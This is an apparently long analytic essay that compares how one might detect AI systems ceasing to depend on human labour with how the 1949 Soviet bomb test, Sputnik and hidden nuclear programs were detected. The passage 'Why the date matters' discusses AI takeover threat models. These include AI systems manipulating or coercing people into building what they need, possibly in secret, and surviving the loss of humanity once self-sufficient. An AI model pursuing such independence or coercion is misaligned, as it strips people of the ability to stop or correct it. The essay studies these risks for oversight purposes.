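# Detecting when AI no longer depends on humans, compared with detecting the first Soviet bomb

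## What AI still needs people for, and what it would mean for that to end

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on physical equipment that people make, run and repair. Some researchers expect machines to take over all of this work eventually, which raises the question of how anyone would know that they had. The first Soviet atomic bomb was detected within weeks of its explosion on 29 August 1949. Burr (2009) recounts from declassified files that filters on an American weather aircraft caught radioactive debris over the North Pacific in September, and that on 23 September, less than four weeks after the explosion, President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. The day AI stops needing people may not be marked by any comparable event, because power stations and chips would work much as they had the day before.

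AI systems depend on humans, as the term is used here, if they would stop working, at once or eventually, without people's physical or mental labour. If a data centre's staff walked out, it would keep running until something broke that software could not work around. How long that takes varies greatly from one piece of equipment to the next.

### The chain behind a running AI system

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the answer comes from a model, a very large file of numbers that does nothing until chips perform arithmetic with it. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, do most of this arithmetic. The GPUs stand in racks in a data centre, a building full of computers with its own cooling and backup power. The data centre draws electricity from a grid supplied by power plants. All of this equipment wears out, so AI also depends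 on the factories that make spare parts and the mines that supply those factories.

People work at every stage of keeping AI running. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that people run the power plants and are essential to making replacements for the countless parts that can break. It estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years before it has to be replaced. Supplying new GPUs is probably the hardest part, because the most advanced ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with steps scattered across the world and only a few key companies at each.

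In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traced the hardware supply chain back to mining in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. To add new hardware without people, AI systems might have to operate robots that mine high-purity quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Then they would have to build places to house the chips and new power sources to run them.

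Much of the knowledge involved exists only in people's heads. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed about how much this matters. Lee imagined that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks stayed behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs (chip factories), because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replied that companies can profit by training AI on exactly this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Nobody has run either experiment. The nearest evidence favours Lee, because other organisations have found this local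 expertise difficult to copy, as AI Impacts notes. But those organisations did not have the AI systems that Cotra has in mind.

Other links need less expertise but require people to be physically present all over the world. Lee mentioned people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and people who move through crawl spaces to connect it. If the chain needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Even where a machine does 99% of a job, a person has to be there for the remaining 1%.

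Clara Collier, the interviewer, asked where the chain stops, since it is hard to separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Cotra also said she wanted someone to map the whole chain and count them.

Machines already do most of the physical work in many industries, but those industries all still need people. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra claims that in every major sector, removing the humans has always cut output to zero. Combine harvesters and seed drills multiply what a farmer can grow, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve. The claim seems right over the long run but is too strong over days or weeks, because a solar farm keeps generating power for a while with nobody there.

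### Operate, repair, expand

AI could become independent of human labour in parts. It might reach any of three levels: operating existing equipment, repairing it by replacing what fails, or expanding it by building more.

People still inspect data centre equipment in person. *What it’s like to work in one of America’s data centers*, a Wall Street Journal feature reprinted in the Hindustan Times, describes the work of James Waddy, a lead engineer at a million-square-foot building in Ashburn, Virginia. He walks 30,000 steps a day, sniffing for burning equipment, feeling tubes for cracks and looking for broken power transformers. On the roof he checks the condensers for damage from pecking birds. The owner, Digital Realty, employs about 50 people there, and up to 120 people may be on site at a time, including guards and customers' staff.

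Estimates for data centres in general run from a few dozen to a few hundred permanent employees each. Josh Pitcock, a senior vice president at Oracle, wrote in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (2026) that a site typically has more than a thousand people as operations begin and grow. He was making the case for data centres to the towns that host them, so the lower range is safer for an ordinary building. Technicians work in shifts around the clock, according to CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers*.

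Repairing a data centre depends on people outside it as well as its own staff. In Thanksgiving week of 2022, a transformer failed a test at one of the data centres that Kurt Bogle looked after for the operator NTT, where he had seven buildings and a staff of about 150. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* reports that he had to find a replacement during a holiday, when suppliers and colleagues were hard to reach, and then arrange the swap with the managers on site without interrupting service. He found a spare that other people had made and stored and could deliver. An AI system that could install a transformer but not obtain one could not have made the repair.

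Experienced people of this kind are scarce. More than half of data centre operators told the Uptime Institute, an industry research body, that they had trouble finding qualified candidates. The shortage had not eased by December 2026, when *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of the jobs stayed open for more than a month. Employers would presumably not advertise for so long if they could do without these workers.

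Expansion uses the most labour by far. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* gives figures for several American sites:

| Site | Workers to build it | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| First Stargate data centre, Abilene, Texas (1 gigawatt) | 6,400 | (no figure) |
| Microsoft, two data centres in Wisconsin | more than 3,000 | about 800 (projected) |
| Google, Kansas City (500 megawatts) | 1,000 (expected) | 200 (expected) |

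The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates in *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* that each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled labour, and each megawatt of new power generation about 6. A one-gigawatt site with new power plants to match would therefore take about 11,000 person-years, not counting the labour of making the chips.

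The data centre is the most obvious place to look for the end of AI's dependence on people, but it is also where the fewest people work. A company that ran a large site with no staff would have removed perhaps a few hundred people from a chain that may involve tens of millions.

The distinction between repair and expansion also blurs over time. For a year or two, repair means fitting spares from a warehouse. Over a decade it means making new GPUs, because the old ones will have worn out, and a group of AI systems that can make GPUs from raw materials already has most of what it needs to build more of everything. The two levels then differ mainly in speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an advanced form of expansion, a material economy that extracts its own materials, assembles robots, builds factories and power plants, and produces more chips to train the AI that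 controls the robots.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's January 2026 post defined that end point as a self-sufficient AI population. The population consists of AI systems and their physical infrastructure, meaning the chips, the industry that produces and powers the chips, and the robots that can build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human being suddenly dropped dead. By "indefinitely" she means until they approach hard physical limits.

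Cotra offered this milestone as a replacement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Commentators had started to claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. Cotra disagreed, but she thought the term was too vague to be worth arguing over, and she wanted a milestone whose consequences anyone could picture.

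Under this definition, AI systems would have to maintain and eventually replace everything they run on just to avoid powering down. At first they might make more copies of themselves through software alone, since more efficient code lets more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, growth would require mines and factories. Later they would have to find new materials when the old sources ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Cotra says explicitly that current AI cannot do this.

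Cotra's definition also depends on what people have actually deployed, not just on what AI can do. This distinguishes it from a similar test for AGI proposed earlier by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Suppose an AI could run every part of the chain if it had the robots, but people still built and maintained the power plants. If everyone then died, the AI might not build robots fast enough to save the grid. In that case it would not have been self-sufficient despite having the skill, though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way out.

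Cotra counts this as an advantage, though one could object that it ties a fact about AI to the business decisions of power companies. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. The industry faces little consumer regulation, and AI companies could buy or build any parts of the supply chain that lagged.

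Lee's reporting on robots has left him much less sure of this. Six years before the interview, he watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus. They worked and seemed useful, and he wrote that they were about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, though he cited the cost of repairs and of the human labour that keeps the robots going as part of the explanation. This disagreement explains some of the decades-long gap between their forecasts.

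A laboratory test can show that an AI is able to do a technician's job, but finding out whether technicians still do that job requires separate evidence.

### Why the date matters

While AI systems need people, people can stop them by declining to work. This control is crude, and using it would also hurt everyone else who relies on the same power plants and factories, but it does not require understanding what happens inside a model. The need also protects people because an AI that destroyed humanity today would destroy the workforce that keeps it running, and so end itself. Cotra argues that AI systems could survive wiping out every last person only if they were already self-sufficient. People lose both protections once AI systems are self-sufficient.

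AI Impacts made the fullest case for the second protection. It was replying to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2022 compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts argued that even if a very intelligent AI worked out how to run the chain alone, it could not be confident of succeeding without trying. People would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. If that is right, an AI approaching independence should leave visible traces, at least if it is cautious.

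As AI Impacts acknowledges, the argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore cares whether it survives. A reader commented that the post also overstates the obstacles, because it leaves out how an AI might try hard to get around them. This objection has some merit. If people vanished, solar panels would still generate power and warehouses would still hold unused chips, so an AI with some capable robots might have years to learn whatever else it needed. The case that killing everyone would be a reckless gamble for an AI looks solid, but the case that it would certainly be fatal to the AI is weaker, and gets weaker as people install more robots.

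AI could also take control without killing anyone. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world, and hold it securely, while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They might manipulate or coerce some people into building what they lack, possibly in secret. In the interview she described a thousand people sustaining an AI population through unskilled labour, wearing head cameras and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought a society of this general kind could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, but he put the number of people at tens of millions and hoped they would refuse.

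The danger depends on how many people the chain still needs. A strike by tens of millions of people would be hard for an AI to prevent or survive. If the chain needs only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors can keep it going even if everyone else refuses. Cotra therefore regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and expects weaker ones to be more directly relevant to policy. She also warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place.

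## How the first Soviet bomb and Sputnik became known

In the spring of 1947 the United States had no way to detect an atomic explosion in another country. Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the armed forces were doing about it and learned that they were doing nothing. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* quotes the first reaction of James Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy: "Hell! We must be doing it!" Few people thought the matter urgent. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led its scientists, both expected the Soviet Union to need another decade to build a bomb, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, a recollection by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three Navy scientists who worked on the detection problem.

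On 16 September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the Army Air Forces overall responsibility for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later they became the separate US Air Force. Doyle Northrup, technical director of the office the Air Force set up for the task, and Donald Rock later described the office's work in the CIA's classified journal. According to them, Eisenhower's order covered collecting and analyzing the data but provided no money and set no priority.

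### Finding a trace that would travel

An atomic explosion in the open air shakes the ground, sends a pressure wave through the atmosphere and leaves radioactive debris. Each of these is a signature, a trace that observers elsewhere can record. The debris consists largely of fission products, the lighter atoms that remain when uranium or plutonium nuclei split. According to the magazine Cabinet (2009), the fireball scoops up dust and earth, and the molten fission products condense around the dust. The wind then carries these particles across borders.

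Oppenheimer doubted that anyone could catch enough of this material, because he thought a bomb exploding high in the air would leave too few particles and that they would be too small to find. In December 1947 an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that suitable instruments existed or could exist. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company that made radiation instruments, calculated that the vaporised bomb material would itself condense into particles that a filter could hold.

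The Air Force could check this within weeks, because the United States was about to test its own bombs at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, in Operation Sandstone. Aircraft with paper filters collected usable amounts of debris, including tiny metallic spheres, thousands of miles away. The seismic and acoustic instruments did poorly. Weather observations during the tests also suggested where over the Pacific to intercept air moving east from the Soviet Union.

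The Navy used the same explosions to test a different way of collecting fallout. Its scientists had noticed that a radiation detector on a laboratory roof gave higher counts when it rained, because rain washes radioactive material out of the air. To concentrate that material, they borrowed a method from Washington's waterworks, which used aluminium sulphate to make suspended dirt clump and sink. In June 1948 Luther Lockhart treated 2,500 gallons of old rainwater from cisterns in the Virgin Islands and brought back 5 gallons of sludge. The proportions of yttrium and cerium isotopes in it matched fallout from the Sandstone explosions. A colleague then sampled ponds in the Aleutian Islands and on Kodiak, Alaska, and found no fission products. The Navy team concluded that no Soviet bomb had exploded in the air in the previous several years.

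By the middle of 1948, the Americans knew what bomb debris was like after a long journey, and they had evidence that none had yet come from the Soviet Union. Northrup and Rock report that the Air Force's initial request of $30 million for a permanent system shrank to $12 million and then to $6 million. A Defense Department committee chaired by Oppenheimer supported work on debris and on telling explosions from earthquakes. It refused to pay for more acoustic research, which looked unpromising at long range.

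### One hundred and eleven false alarms

An interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949. Each day one weather plane flew from Fairbanks, Alaska, to the North Pole and back, and another flew to Japan. The crews did not know what they were looking for, only that at set intervals they had to depressurise the aircraft so that someone could change a sheet of paper in a sampler. After landing, technicians held the paper to a Geiger counter and raised an alert if the count exceeded a threshold.

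Every alert was a possible Soviet bomb until somebody explained it. The first 111 all had other causes, such as volcanic eruptions or variation in background radiation. For a while, some aircraft confused matters by returning radioactive from almost every flight, because they were still contaminated from flying close to the explosions at Eniwetok.

The warning system stayed in use after 111 alarms, all of them false, because a false alarm did little harm. The Geiger counter only had to be sensitive, since Tracerlab's chemists could then analyze the filter, a slower but far more specific test. The false alarms also gave the chemists practice. The Air Force could therefore make the first stage even more sensitive, and on 1 August 1949 it halved the threshold for aircraft filters from 100 counts a minute to 50.

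### Alert 112

On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. One of its filters, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts a minute. That was enough to trigger an alert only because the threshold had been lowered within the previous five weeks. A second filter from the same flight gave 153 counts a minute, which would have triggered an alert under the old threshold too, so the change probably did not affect the outcome.

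On the Saturday of a holiday weekend, the Alaska station kept measuring how fast the radioactivity on the first filter was fading. As the staff in Washington plotted the results, the curve looked more and more like that of fresh fission products. They found this hard to accept because Friday's intelligence briefing had given 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb, but they sent out more planes anyway. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights covered the area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute.

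On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, was still undecided about the cause of the contamination. In the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) he gave several possibilities, including an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. He also allowed for waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant (Lynch, 2019, *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*). A volcano was plausible because one in northern Japan had erupted on 2 September. Distinguishing between these explanations required chemical analysis, because Geiger counter readings were not enough.

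### How debris gives a date

Each radioactive isotope has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay, and neither weather nor chemical change affects it as the debris travels. A bomb creates its fission products almost at once, in proportions that chemists can learn from earlier tests. The short-lived isotopes then decay faster than the long-lived ones, so chemists can estimate when the bomb exploded from the ratio between them.

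Suppose, for simplicity, that a bomb makes equal numbers of atoms of three isotopes, and that a laboratory analyses the debris 11 days later.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum-99 | 2.75 days | 6% |
| Barium-140 | 12.75 days | 55% |
| Zirconium-95 | 64 days | 89% |

The chemists do not know the age. They find about 14.2 atoms of zirconium for every atom of molybdenum. If R is that ratio, S the shorter half-life and L the longer one, the age is

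t = log₂(R) ÷ (1/S − 1/L)

Log₂(14.2) is 3.83, and 1/2.75 − 1/64 is 0.348. Dividing the first by the second gives 11 days, so debris that reached this state on 9 September would date from 29 August. The sample size cancels out, so it does not matter how much of the cloud the aircraft caught. Real bombs make the isotopes in unequal numbers, and chemists correct for that.

The barium and zirconium in the same sample also give an age of 11 days. This agreement distinguishes a bomb from a reactor. Fission in a reactor is continuous, so zirconium builds up while molybdenum decays almost as fast as it forms. If the debris had leaked from a reactor after 100 days of steady running, the molybdenum and zirconium would give an age of about 11 days, but the barium and zirconium would give about 28. A single explosion could not produce both ages. Tracerlab accepted an explosion as the source only if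 all the dates, which Invention & Technology calls "radioactive birthdays", coincided.

### Checking the answer

Tracerlab's chemists found that the fission products in the debris had all formed at about the same time. They put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, within an hour of the actual time. Some of that accuracy may have been luck, because the Air Force office that employed Tracerlab reported only that the date lay between 27 and 30 August. The debris also pointed to a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell around the core. The US Weather Bureau traced the winds backwards from where the planes had met the cloud and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August.

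The Air Force sent part of a filter to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where Roderick Spence's group found fission products that were probably no more than a month old. Spence had earlier helped Tracerlab improve its methods, so the two laboratories could in principle have made the same mistake.

The Navy's evidence was more independent, because it used a different collector and did its own chemistry, on a budget request of $80,000. Since April it had been collecting rain from clean aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak, after discovering that its laboratory's own roof still leached fallout from American tests. Both stations picked up the Soviet cloud in September. The Kodiak samples were so radioactive that the Navy's chemists did not think an Air Force filter giving a few counts a minute was worth their time. From the isotope ratios they concluded that the explosion had probably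 happened no earlier than 24 August. Friedman and colleagues regret that the Navy had abandoned most of an earlier network of some 75 ground instruments in 1948. With hindsight, they believe that most of the network's stations in the United States would have detected the test.

British aircraft found the cloud north of Scotland because the United States had told Britain it was coming. Burr notes that the next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September, so without the warning Britain might have missed important evidence.

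A panel of experts under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, reviewed the findings. Oppenheimer, who had doubted that the method could work, was a member. The panel considered other explanations, found none technically likely, and concluded in a letter of 20 September that an atomic bomb had gone off. A separate panel had just recommended cutting the detection budget, and on 16 September the Defense Department's research board ordered further spending halted. The Air Force had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order while its laboratories were still analysing the debris.

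The detection lag, the time between an event and the moment someone responsible knows of it, was five days for the first alert and about three weeks for a conclusion the President could rely on. At a meeting on 23 September, some participants wanted a few more days for analysis. Then a caller reported that a rumour of the test would be public within an hour, and the announcement went out immediately. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) referred to an "atomic explosion" without giving its date or the method of detection. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin, who had wanted secrecy and did not know that the Americans had a detection system.

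Sound from the explosion had also reached American instruments in August. When the alert came, analysts searched the acoustic and seismic records and found nothing. They later re-examined the acoustic records in minute detail and found weak signals at two stations. Northrup and Rock say that these fixed the place as Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the yield at about 20 kilotons. Their account may be slightly simplified, since Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* says that the Air Force ranked the actual site as one of the less probable areas.

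### The forecast that stayed at 1953

The CIA's analysts were still predicting a Soviet bomb for 1953 while the planes were collecting debris from the first test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates. In October 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury says the estimates became more precise and less accurate. He says the 1953 date last appeared on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, but Burr cites a memorandum from the same office that repeated it on 20 September, the day of the Bush panel's letter.

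The analysts had good evidence but discounted it. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American production was three to five tons a year. The only use for that much calcium of such purity was making uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The CIA calculated that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But prewar geological surveys implied that they did not have enough ore for that. The analysts trusted the surveys and decided that the Soviet programme must be going badly. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

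They also used the American project as a timetable, although the Soviets had spies and German scientists and already knew that a bomb could work. They gave some weight to the absence of reports as well. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate observed that there were not even low-grade rumours of the Soviets making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor, but added that a graphite reactor remained possible. The reactor that produced the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb did use graphite.

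The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (October 1949) compared the test only with the agency's earlier "earliest possible" date of mid-1950 and left out its estimate of mid-1953. Hillenkoetter likewise told a congressional committee that the CIA had been off by a few months. The committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 estimate.

The detection succeeded despite the forecast because Strauss and the Air Force had not waited for the analysts to call a test likely. According to Northrup and Rock, the network was operating two years before the earliest date anyone expected it to have something to detect. Building monitoring for the end of AI's dependence on humans only when forecasters say it is near would be the opposite approach.

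### Sputnik

The Soviet Union treated its first satellite differently and made sure the whole world could hear it. Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957. It was a metal sphere 58 centimetres across, weighing about 84 kilograms, with a one-watt transmitter that sent short beeps on two frequencies near 20 and 40 megahertz. Amateur radio operators could pick up the lower frequency on ordinary shortwave sets. The beeps continued for about three weeks, until the batteries ran down.

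Anyone with a suitable receiver could therefore check the Soviet claim without Soviet help. At Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, William Guier and George Weiffenbach measured how the frequency of the satellite's signal shifted as it approached and receded, and worked out the orbit from the shift. Convincing officials that the 1949 test had happened, by contrast, had required aircraft, chemists and a panel of experts.

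Soviet plans for a satellite were public before Sputnik was launched. In the summer of 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme due to run from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The Soviet Union declared a similar intention within days. In mid-1957 a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published the frequencies on which the satellite would transmit. The American tracking stations were nevertheless set up for 108 megahertz, the frequency that scientists had agreed on for the programme, and their operators had to adapt the equipment after the launch. The launch also astonished the public. Many Americans had assumed that their own country would be first, and the Soviet announcement had done little to change that.

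Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket that could put 84 kilograms into orbit, and a rocket that powerful could also throw a warhead a very long way. Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile a few weeks earlier. But Sputnik's radio signals gave no evidence that a warhead would survive its return through the atmosphere or hit its target, and the dummy warheads on the early test flights had broken up on the way down. Above all, the launch did not reveal how many missiles the Soviet Union had or meant to build.

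### The missile gap

Many Americans nevertheless drew conclusions about the number of Soviet missiles. In 1958 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have several hundred intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap", meaning a coming Soviet lead, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961 the agencies revised their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably 10 or fewer, and the United States was ahead.

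Before the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, analysts underestimated the Soviet program because they let an assumed shortage of uranium outweigh signs of real production. After Sputnik they made the opposite mistake and overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. They treated its demonstrated skill and an estimate of what its factories could make as something close to a plan. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon, slow to fuel and dependent on huge launch pads, and the Soviet leadership chose to deploy very few of them.

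A film of a robot replacing a server in an unattended data centre would be about as informative as Sputnik was. It would show that a robot can do the task, but not how many data centres are maintained that way.

### Why the 1949 detection worked

Four conditions made the detection possible, and the history around it gives some idea of what happens when each is missing.

The Soviet test was one sudden event that created all the fission products at once, so analysts could date the debris and compare that date with the winds. Plutonium production is continuous, so there was no single event to date. The Americans tried to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union was producing by sampling the world's air for krypton-85, a radioactive gas released in the process. According to Burr, they had difficulty subtracting what other countries had released and did not know how the gas spread. Observers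 also lack a single event to date when a state never openly tests its bomb.

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere unavoidably left a trace of radioactive debris. In 1949 the Soviets learned through Kim Philby, their spy at the British embassy in Washington, how the Americans had detected their first bomb, but they still could not hide later atmospheric tests. Airborne detection lost its importance only after the test-ban treaty of 1963, when testing moved underground and the debris mostly stayed there. Since the end of AI's dependence on humans may leave no such trace, an unavoidable trace may be the hardest of the four conditions to reproduce.

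The Americans had built their detection network before the first Soviet test. The radioactive cloud was over the Pacific within days, too soon for Congress to have funded a network in response. Building the network took about two years, even though the Americans could calibrate it on their own bombs. Nobody can yet calibrate an instrument on a self-sufficient AI population, because there has never been one.

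The confirmation was at least partly independent. Truman had to contradict his own intelligence agency's secret estimate, and he could because the Air Force's contractor, the Navy and the British had each examined different samples and agreed. Estimates of the missile gap had no comparable check for about three years. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the estimates fell after satellites began photographing much more of it in August 1960.

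## Nuclear capabilities that no test announced

By almost every account, Israel built nuclear weapons without a test that the world could recognise, and South Africa has admitted doing the same. Other countries stopped just short of a bomb, and outsiders argued for years about how close they were. These cases weaken the contrast between a nuclear threshold that a country crosses on a particular day and an AI threshold that nobody can date. When governments could not wait for a test, they counted uranium and plutonium, much as someone might judge AI's independence from human labour by counting robots and chips.

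### Israel's undeclared arsenal

American intelligence agencies thought as early as 1968 that Israel could assemble nuclear weapons just by connecting the "last wires", as Levite and Dalton recount in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay. France had allegedly let Israeli scientists watch French tests and use the data, which may have given the Israelis enough confidence to do without a test of their own.

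Israel had promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, asked Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, what the word meant. Rabin answered that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count. The next year President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would tolerate the bomb as long as Israel did not acknowledge it publicly. Egypt, Israel's main enemy, largely accepted the official Israeli position until the war of 1973.

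Leaked American intelligence about Israel's nuclear program appeared in the press in 1970, and in 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it. Israel has still not confirmed that it has the bomb. American officials had a fairly good idea of what was happening at the time, so the public stayed uncertain for so long mostly because those officials kept quiet. Detecting a change does not help the public if the people who detect it have reasons not to disclose it.

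### South Africa and the Vela flash

In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States found that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. South Africa had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium for its bombs. Both governments pressed South Africa to stop, and it abandoned the site but continued with the bomb. It eventually built six, using a simple design that engineers consider reliable without a full test. President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and did not disclose them until March 1993. By then inspectors had been checking South Africa's uranium accounts for more than a year without being told what most of the uranium had been for.

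South Africa may also have been involved in a secret test. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded this pattern 41 times before, each time because of a nuclear test.

A panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer, nevertheless told the White House in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had disagreed in a way they had not in earlier tests. The panel thought the signal could have been sunlight reflecting off debris from a tiny meteoroid that hit the satellite. American planes looked for radioactive debris and found none. But the Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds consistent with an explosion,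 and sheep in Australia had traces of radioactive iodine in their thyroids. Many researchers now believe that Israel carried out a nuclear test, perhaps with South African help. De Klerk denied in 1993 that South Africa had ever conducted a nuclear test.

In 1949 the American filter samples, the Navy's rainwater samples and the wind calculations all pointed to a Soviet nuclear test. The main evidence for a suspected test in 1979 was one odd reading from an ageing satellite, and the other traces were too faint to settle whether one had occurred. Even a sudden explosion can remain in dispute for decades if it leaves only one clear signature.

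### India hides its preparations

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for another test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence when he confronted them, which also gave them an idea of what the satellites could see. India called the test off.

When India again prepared for a nuclear test in 1998, its engineers worked largely at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place before morning. Scientists visited the site in army uniform. On 11 May India exploded three devices, and American intelligence learned of the test from the Indian government's announcement. A review led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, found that analysts had assumed Indian leaders would reason like Americans. The party that had just won the election had promised in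 its manifesto to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal.

India had hidden its preparations, but seismic stations easily recorded the explosion of 11 May. On 13 May India announced two more explosions, both very small, which the stations had not recorded. If India had kept quiet about them, other countries might never have known.

### Counting material

All of these countries passed through a period of nuclear latency, when they could have built a nuclear weapon quickly but had not done so. Writers disagree about how to use the term. Levite and Dalton reserve it for capabilities that a country acquires as a by-product of peaceful or other military work, with no plan to use them for a bomb. They call a deliberate effort to keep the option open "hedging". In their terms, a "threshold" state could have at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. Japan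 could probably develop weapons within months, because it has separated plutonium since the 1970s, but Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that it plans to.

A latent state has nothing to test, so outsiders need another measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb. This amount includes material lost during manufacture, so it can be larger than the amount in a finished bomb. For uranium, it counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction and makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the amounts and gives estimates of the time needed to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

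| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times are the basis for "timely detection", the idea that inspectors should discover missing material before a government could finish a bomb with it. The times are cautious because they apply to a government that has already built the necessary plants and tested everything else. The inspection schedule is less cautious. Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). On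 the IAEA's figures, a government that took some the day after a visit could have its bomb parts before the next visit.

A committee chose the numbers, though they look like physical constants. The IAEA's advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Officials and journalists have since come to treat them as the actual threshold.

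### A worked breakout estimate

Breakout time usually means the time a country would need, once it decided to, to produce one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, which is about 90% uranium-235. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If W is the work required and C is the amount of work a country's centrifuges can do in a year, the breakout time in years is

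t = W ÷ C

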